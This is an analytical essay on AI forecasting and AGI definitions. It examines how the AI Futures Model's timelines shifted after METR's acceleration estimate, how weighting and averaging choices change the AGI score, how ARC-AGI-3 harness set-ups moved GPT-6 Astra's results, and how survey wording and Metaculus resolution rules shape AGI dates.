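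The forecasters also estimated the growth rate from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model was unusually strong for its date. Consistent exaggeration would have little effect on the doubling time, but the two surveys weren't directly comparable. The earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

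Revenue is easy to count, but it is a less direct measure of capability because it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The forecasters observe that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index, and then guess how much a company would earn when it had just automated coding.

Kokotajlo found that all three indicators gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the required horizon, uplift and revenue. The forecasters admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing values. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift values.

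If the time horizon alone still gave about the same date as uplift and revenue, switching indicators can't have moved Kokotajlo's date much. The half-year shift came mostly from new data and revised guesses.

Each forecaster then adjusted the output by hand. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and reduced it to 60%. Lifland pushed his date later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had with the version behind *AI 2027*. His 90th percentile was October 2070, 40 years after Kokotajlo's.

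### November: a forecast built on METR's estimate

Less than three months later, METR's published assessment of Anthropic implied that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Kokotajlo's August settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

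One method extended the recent pace in a straight line until AI reached the research taste of the best human, which gave a date of July or September 2027. Another extended the labour uplift that Anthropic's employees report, which gave mid-2028. A third used the old AI Futures Model but kept only the simulations in which AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the median date later, because it ruled out many of the fastest-growing simulations.

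This filtering provides a new way to estimate research taste. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Nobody had measured that taste, and the estimate is inferred from the speed-up and the structure of the model, in which better taste is one of the few ways to get so much acceleration so early. If the model underestimates how much coding agents help, the speed-up could be just as large with much poorer taste. Direct evidence points towards poorer taste, since models designed evaluations for METR's staff and the staff found none of them useful. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

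The 1.7 figure depends heavily on assumptions about task difficulty. Under METR's alternative assumptions, and with AI's share of the extra speed kept at 80%, it could be anywhere from 1.08 to 2.5. At 1.08, there would have been nothing for the August model to explain.

Most of the revision came from a new indicator that included models outsiders had never seen, together with METR's guess about why progress had sped up. Some of it came from new events, because Anthropic's latest unreleased models continued the faster trend. But METR dated the change of pace to October 2025, ten months before the August forecast. In that forecast, the forecasters put the current growth of Epoch AI's index at 15 points a year, while METR's figure for Anthropic's internal version of the index since October was 29.

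The change of indicator also reversed the group's view of its own forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median prediction gave 84%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. In November the group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind the scenario on benchmarks and revenue but ahead on acceleration, so anyone who scales a forecast by "the pace of *AI 2027*" has to choose which measure to use.

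Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revision was in the right direction but too large, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Much of what METR reported matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, so he thought forecasters should have changed their estimates earlier and more gradually. The criticism is fair, since the forecast shifted by a year or more when one report appeared. But outsiders had some reason to wait for METR, because the companies' statements relied heavily on staff surveys.

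Naam raises the opposite objection, that at 80% success, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal research tasks, and 114 times as long as Google's. This gap seriously weakens forecasts that rely on time horizons. It weakens the November forecast less, since that rests mainly on METR's acceleration estimate, but it is a reason to doubt that fast progress on well-specified tasks will soon carry over to the rest of research.

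### What a simple model hides and a detailed one invents

The AI Futures Model includes research taste as a multiplier on research effort. Kwa's model leaves it out, which has the same effect as fixing the multiplier at 1. Kwa's reason is that early research taste is much like the planning that goes into coding, so the automated fraction f already covers some of it. Kwa says the omission makes the model unsuitable for predicting what happens after AI automates research, when superhuman taste could matter most.

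The model has no room for AI that picks better experiments, and this omission already matters by November 2026. With the values in the worked example, AI can do about 61% of research tasks by that date. That makes software progress 1.24 times as fast as it would be without AI, and overall progress, which includes growth in compute, only about 1.13 times as fast. The model would not have predicted METR's estimate either, because AI in the model can speed up research only by freeing people from tasks, and extra labour has a small exponent. A reader who sees only the median of 2032 would not know about the omission.

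A detailed model can include a hard-to-measure variable, but someone has to supply its values. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the November model that splits research taste into transfer and validity. Transfer is the share of a small experiment's gain that survives at full scale, which developers can check and train for. Validity is how well the measured gain matches the research's actual goal, which is much harder to check. If both improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts AI that beats top experts in June 2027. If validity improves by only half a standard deviation, the predicted date is February 2029.

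The value of one half is as much a guess as the value of three. But the comparison shows that 20 months of the forecast depend on whether AI gets better at a kind of judgement that nobody can yet score. Kwa's model could not have shown this dependence. It would be a mistake to treat either date as a finding. These forecasters draw the parameter from a range, which spreads out the dates but adds no information about where in the range the true value lies.

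Testing the models on past data would normally show whether the extra detail improves their forecasts. Kwa considers a backtest infeasible because AI automated very little research before 2025, and automation is the main effect the model describes. The same problem applies to research taste in the AI Futures Model. The November result is the closest either model has come to a test, and it is evidence against the August settings if METR is right. But it can't show which of the 33 parameters was wrong. If forecasters adjust several of them to fit one uncertain number, the model will agree with METR even if its account of research taste is wrong.

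Kwa's model is the better starting point for estimating the date of automation, because a reader can see that the answer depends mainly on two guesses and can change them. The AI Futures Model is more useful for finding out which guesses matter for what follows automation. With Lifland's estimates, it gives a 38% chance that taste alone could drive an explosion, but that percentage mostly reflects his uncertainty about how fast taste improves.

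## How much does an index change when its makers disagree about the target?

The effect of any one disputed definition on the result is hard to see in a forecasting model with 33 parameters, but easier to see in an index whose component scores are public, because anyone can recalculate the total.

The AGI score is such an index. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and an AI with all 100 counts as AGI.

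| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or applying a formatting standard agreed earlier in the week.

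These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, and scores for newer models are hard to find. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. This may be partly because the framework is a list of tasks that people grade by hand, so nobody can simply run it on each new model. Graders can also reach slightly different totals. An earlier version of the figures had GPT-5 at 58%.

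### Different weights

Someone who thinks good notes can replace stored memories might drop memory storage from the index, which would give GPT-5 a score of 63%. Another person might double its weight because they think it is the main thing AI lacks, and the same test results would then give a score of 52%.

| Change to the index | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Drop long-term memory storage | 63% |
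| Merge memory storage and retrieval into one ability | 61% |
| Double the weight of memory storage | 52% |
| Drop reading and writing | 52% |
| Add smell, touch, sense of movement and physical coordination, all scored 0 | 41% |

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory doesn't settle which of these versions is right. As *A minimal dynamical model* notes, an older form of the theory has one factor for storing and retrieving memories, and a standard list of broad abilities has 16 entries, including the four in the last row. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. That choice is reasonable, but it changes the index by 16 points.

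They chose equal weights to reward breadth and cover the main areas of cognition. They describe the weights as one of many possible configurations and accept that others could be reasonable. Dawes's results for equal weights give little support for this choice, because the AGI score has no later outcome to be checked against.

The weights are also less equal than they look. Within the ten abilities, transcribing speech is worth four points and having a natural-sounding voice three, while planning is worth one. Vision counts for more than its ten points, because visual tests also appear under working memory and reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when someone described the puzzles in words. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its reasoning points because of weak visual perception.

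An index-maker could try to avoid choosing weights by estimating them from data. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, using the first principal component, which captured 90% of the variance. On the resulting scale, Llama 2 scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58 and o1-preview scores 100. But the ends of the scale are the weakest and strongest models in the sample, so a score of 100 doesn't mean that a model matches a person. The method would also give no weight to long-term memory storage, the ability that Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because scores on a test don't vary when every model gets zero.

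The choice of weights also affects forecasts. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. With equal weights, an AI that is perfect at everything else needs half of the memory storage points to reach 95%. If storage counts double, it needs 73% of them, and if storage is dropped, it needs none. Khoja and Hiscott thought that only storage would take a breakthrough and that ordinary research and engineering would probably close the other gaps, so dropping storage from the index should make the forecast date earlier.

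The evidence that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 depends less on the choice of weights. GPT-5 leads by 30 points with equal weights, 33 without memory storage and 27 with storage counted twice.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

A plain average lets ten points for mathematics cancel out ten missing points for memory. The degree to which an index allows this is its compensability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could look general on such an index while failing completely at something essential. Fourati proposes to vary the compensability with a generalised mean:

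M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, and the exponent p sets how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the plain average, and lower values of p penalise uneven scores more.

With p at 0.5, the calculation takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. GPT-5's roots range from 0 for memory storage to 10 for mathematics and average 7.0, so its overall score is 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, which is zero if any score is zero.

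Fourati also imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The last column applies that change to the scores above.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 49% | 57% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The same improvement in memory raises the plain average by 3 points and the geometric mean by 54. A developer could raise the plain average by working on almost anything, but would have to start with memory to raise the geometric mean.

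Fourati's figure for GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. Nearly all of the difference comes from replacing each zero with one-millionth of full marks, and the rest comes from using the earlier scores, which totalled 58%. With the same replacement, the scores above give 15%, but replacing each zero with 1% of full marks would give 39%. No memory test could distinguish a model at one-millionth of human ability from one at zero, so the geometric mean here mostly reflects an arbitrary constant.

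To avoid relying on one exponent, Fourati averages the result over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Somebody still has to choose the range. Consider an AI with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its plain average is 90%, but its average over Fourati's range is about 36%, because an exact zero on one ability makes the result zero for every exponent at or below 0. An AI that scores 40% on all ten abilities gets 40%, so it ranks higher. People will disagree about whether that ranking is sensible because they disagree about what "general" means.

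One argument for the stricter measure is that it agrees better with hard benchmarks. Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because a model's score depends on how hard the puzzles are, and harder or easier ones would have matched a different exponent. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

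The better argument against a plain average comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison of intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that an AI with a score of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. If the comparison is right, averaging the scores is the wrong way to combine them. They say the total is convenient but could mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside it.

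Whether one ability can substitute for another is partly an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task. An AI can fix a bug in an afternoon without remembering the previous day. In a job that builds on months of experience, it might fail even if it is very good at mathematics, unless written notes can replace memory. Evaluators could test this by checking whether models with poor memory do worse on long projects than their other scores would predict. Nobody has such results for the ten abilities, so the choice of exponent is still a guess about how well they substitute for one another in the tasks that matter.

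The geometric mean can also be applied too strictly. Each ability consists of smaller tests, and Fourati applies the geometric mean to those as well. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70% to 19% because of a zero on one test worth a single point, and its vision and hearing scores fall almost to zero. Without the tiny constant that replaces zeros, any AI that could not keep a musical beat would score zero for general intelligence. A profoundly deaf adult, who could score around 90% on the plain average, might also score zero.

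### Why use people as the template?

Hendrycks and colleagues start from human psychology because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also spent decades building tests that isolate particular abilities, and almost all major intelligence tests now draw on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Testing abilities separately makes it harder for an AI's strengths to mask its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a model might keep a whole project in its context because it can't otherwise remember it, or search the web because its recall of facts is unreliable.

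Aguilera Briones objects to the AGI score on the grounds that a test can work well on people and still measure something else in a machine. A century of use shows that examiners can give the tests consistently, but not that a given score means the same thing for a person and a language model. For example, repeating a list of digits strains a person's working memory, but a language model still has the list in its input. The ten abilities also come from patterns in how people differ, and AI models may differ in other ways, as Epoch AI's four-ability index suggested.

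It is also hard to define a workaround. People use notebooks and libraries, and we don't take this as evidence that they can't think. The framework allows GPT-5 to reason at length before answering, though one might equally describe this as using fluent writing to make up for weak reasoning. An AI that used searches and notes to do everything a well-educated adult does would never reach 100%. That may be the right result for someone studying how minds work, but an employer would have little reason to care about the shortfall.

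### Rival targets and an audit of them

Some definitions of AGI don't use a profile of abilities. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is attractive because work is what makes AGI matter to most people. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also be worth a great deal, so economic value is not a sign of general intelligence.

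ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, if a model has trained on a million similar problems, solving another is little evidence of AGI. ARC Prize therefore designs its puzzles to be unfamiliar.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers, rather than setting a single threshold. Its performance levels run from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" to "superhuman", and it treats autonomy as a further dimension. DeepMind rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI". Its later framework is based on cognitive abilities.

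In June 2026, Aguilera Briones audited these definitions by asking whether each could settle a public claim that AGI had arrived. The audit rates each definition on whether it is testable, requires breadth, states a position on autonomy, specifies whom the AI has to match, and keeps the same meaning over time. It separately records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who can certify or check that verdict, and who may change the rule.

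The test case was a claim, like those made from 2023 to 2025, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are accepted as broad enough |
| Economic work | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| DeepMind's levels | "Emerging", below "competent" |
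| The ten human abilities | No, because of gaps such as memory storage |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No, because of low scores on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, since no single definition is possible | Refuses to give a verdict |

The claim sounds stronger than it is because it combines two standards. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with "a well-educated adult", but they require a match on all ten abilities. A match on "many cognitive tasks" need only cover the tasks the speaker has in mind.

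No definition got the top rating on every criterion. The definitions based on ten abilities and on learning efficiency did best, with high ratings for testability, breadth and a clear comparison with people. The definition based on performance on chosen tasks did worst, because whoever makes the claim can also choose the tasks. These ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says independent raters still need to try the procedure. The verdicts also rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on learning efficiency relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which Gemini Deep Think had already far exceeded under different test conditions.

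### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

The question became less hypothetical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither named a definition or a test. Before the announcement, Brockman had agreed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

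The AGI Society compared Astra against tests proposed since 1950, on the premise that none is generally accepted. The tests include Turing's imitation game, having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, an employment test, DeepMind's levels, and a list of ten varied tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. For the imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

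The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone could have cited the FrontierMath score to argue that Astra was AGI, or the AutomationBench score to argue that it wasn't.

OpenAI's work in mathematics also raised the question of which system the claim was about. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks, the company announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society argues that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

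The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize ran Astra in two set-ups:

- The standard set-up is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7%.
- The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9%, at a lower cost.

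The set-up affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter, well above its best result in the standard set-up.

The lower score is ambiguous. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, the scoring squares the model's efficiency relative to people, so an AI that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 gets 1%. If every level counts equally, a model could score 62.7% by solving all the levels with about 26% more moves than people need, or by matching people on 62.7% of the levels and failing the rest.

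Many reports then compared results from different set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard set-up, a comparison TNW had also made. That comparison made Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but in the standard set-up it was about eight times Sol's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much retaining reasoning and condensing the history affected Sol's results.

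Either set-up can be defended as the fairer test. People remember their reasoning between moves, so removing a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that no human player had. But François Chollet, who created the puzzles, has argued that software built around a model contains human intelligence, and that a true AGI should need no human in the loop. ARC Prize treats the set-ups as measuring different things and now reports both, but it expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard one. By that standard, Astra was not yet an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues might also discount the higher score, since condensing a long history resembles the workarounds for poor memory that they warn about.

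Even "as efficiently as a human" can mean either in as few moves or with as little energy. Through the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. But people still use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while each of Astra's test runs cost thousands of dollars.

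ARC Prize called Astra a step change but not AGI. When the organisation launched the games, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. This caution is sensible, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. But it weakens the June audit's high testability rating for this definition, because a low score on the puzzles had counted against AGI while a nearly perfect one did not establish it. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

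A looser definition led to a different answer. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* counts as AGI a first stage called "competent AGI", which works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester concluded that this stage was arriving. Many people would call an AI confined to one domain the opposite of general.

### Do definitions diverge as AI gets closer?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that definitions of AGI diverge more as the target gets nearer. Weak AI fails every definition, so the differences between them don't matter until AI meets some definitions and not others.

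The AGI score shows the same effect on a small scale. GPT-4 scores 30% if memory storage is dropped and 25% if its weight is doubled, a gap of about 5 points. For GPT-5, the gap is about 11 points. An AI with zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would score 100% under the first choice and 82% under the second, so the two sides would disagree about whether it was AGI.

The gap grows because memory stays at zero while the other abilities improve. If memory had improved in step with the rest, the two versions would have given the same scores, and an AI with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100% whatever the weights or the exponent. So Irving's argument holds as long as progress is uneven, as it was for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

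Rival definitions of AGI need not converge so neatly. An AI could have all ten human abilities and still cost more than the workers it was meant to replace, or lack the robot body that some of their jobs require. Another AI could take over most paid work by relying on notes and search, yet never earn full marks for memory. Two people who both expected "AGI by 2030" might then disagree in 2030 about whether the same system counted as AGI, and so whether they had been right.

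## How far does the wording of the target move a forecast?

A forecast of when "AGI" will arrive depends on which event the forecaster has in mind. Researchers can measure how much this matters by surveying similar people with differently worded questions and comparing the dates they give.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for taking part. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15%) responded. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be more likely to answer.

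Random subsets of the respondents gave forecasts for two milestones:

- High-level machine intelligence (1,714 people): unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour (774 people): for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both groups were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

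The team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Earlier surveys in the series had found the same kind of gap, starting with the one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017):

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
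| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast dates for full automation and high-level machine intelligence are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Only the people who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured physical work only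 when they read the word "occupation", or thought about adoption despite the instructions.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by independently varying the assumption about science, the warm-up questions and the reminder about feasibility, which would make eight versions of the question. With 774 respondents, only about 97 people would get each version, but testing the effect of each of the three changes would still use all 774, with 387 on each side.

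The date of 2116 is also less reliable than it looks. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years away, so their probabilities for the next century come from extending the fitted curve. The team also recorded "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of the respondents had said "never", the average curve would have reached 50% only once everyone else averaged 62.5%. Neither problem has much effect on the early dates, but the two milestones still differ there. The average curve reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

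Other surveys have used looser definitions. For the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could reach that milestone even if they never mastered one of the tasks, which would rule out high-level machine intelligence.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

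Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for some milestones).

For high-level machine intelligence, people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Both groups had the same definition of the milestone, so the definition doesn't explain the difference. Someone with consistent beliefs would produce the same curve whether they gave years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate and gave the two equal weight.

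Two surveys could therefore publish dates 17 years apart even if their respondents believed the same things. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but this is still good evidence of a change in opinion because both surveys used both formats.

The dates themselves are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those with a Millennium Prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about three years later.

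### What the 2050 forecast means

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

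- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80%, but gave 2047 as the year.

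So 2050 is not the year by which the median expert thinks AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| Year | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the headline.

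Forecasts also depend on whether respondents take the vote into account. A panellist who expects a system to qualify in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045, but would answer 2040 if they overlooked the vote. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread an earlier question from the same panel in this way, because it was long and complicated and didn't remind them that it was about the panel's future opinion. After the criticism, the institute corrected its description of the question in *Introducing LEAP*, its post on the early results, but maintained that its main findings still held.

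The institute's own summary of the 2026 question differs from the question itself. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that excelled at most work but was very poor at one occupation, such as teaching, could satisfy the footnote and fail the full definition. A system slightly better than a 90th-percentile professional at everything would meet the full definition but not the footnote's.

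### Settling a question about AGI

The institute's vote is a resolution rule, which forecasters agree on in advance to decide how a question turned out. Without one, nobody could score the forecasts. Other questions use a list of tests instead of a vote.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions about when general AI will be devised, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets the easier target. The criteria for the harder one also appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, Manifold. Several of the tests are versions of the Turing test, in which judges talk to an AI and a person and try to tell which is which.

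| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the AI |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Do well on MMLU, the test of academic subjects |
| Maths or programming | Do well on the SAT, a US university entrance exam | Do well on APPS, a set of programming problems |
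| Action | Play a classic Atari game | Assemble a model car |
| Estimate in October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Estimate in October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions require a single system to pass all four tests. By early December 2026, the Metaculus estimate for the harder question had moved to April 2030. Forecasters were still very uncertain in October, when the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

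Over the year to October, the harder question's date moved forward by more than two and a half years, while the easier one's moved by about six weeks. The easier question's remaining requirements may explain the difference. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick thought in February that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. But he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, so someone would still have to show that a single system could meet all the criteria. AI companies have little commercial reason to test their best models on an old video game, and the forecast probably depends partly on whether anyone runs that test.

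*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had called the Turing test, not the game, the hardest of the four criteria, because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the AI fail.

When a question requires several criteria to be met, the date depends on the last one met. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that AI will pass the conversation, knowledge and programming tests by 2030, but gives it only a 50% chance of assembling the model car. The forecaster's probability for "general AI" by 2030 can't exceed 50%, and the forecast is mostly about robotics. The knowledge test now has almost no effect on the date. A separate Metaculus question about MMLU, isinlor's *AI competence in diverse fields of expertise* (2020), already resolved in June 2025.

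An AI could meet the criteria without matching most people's idea of AGI. Longterm Wiki warns that a system could pass all the tests for "general AI" and still be unable to work independently enough to replace human workers. A play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the system that met the criteria AGI. Very few people had traded in it, and the answer depends on one person's judgement, so the figure is little more than evidence that some people have this concern.

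Conversely, an AI that did all office work but could not control a robot well enough to build a model car would transform the economy without resolving the question. In a Turing test, a judge might recognise a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. The chatbot would then fail because of its developer's policy, however intelligent it was.

Sometimes the resolution rule gives no answer. Metaculus asked when the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal to an AI. The forecast was July 2031, but in 2025 Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous".

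Forecasts can also differ when the criteria are identical. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has given an expected year of 2036, about six years later than Metaculus. The Manifold version has far fewer participants, and it reports the mean rather than the median. A small chance of a very late date can raise the mean considerably while barely affecting the median.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

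For several years, a large commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI also depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces its terms from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology.

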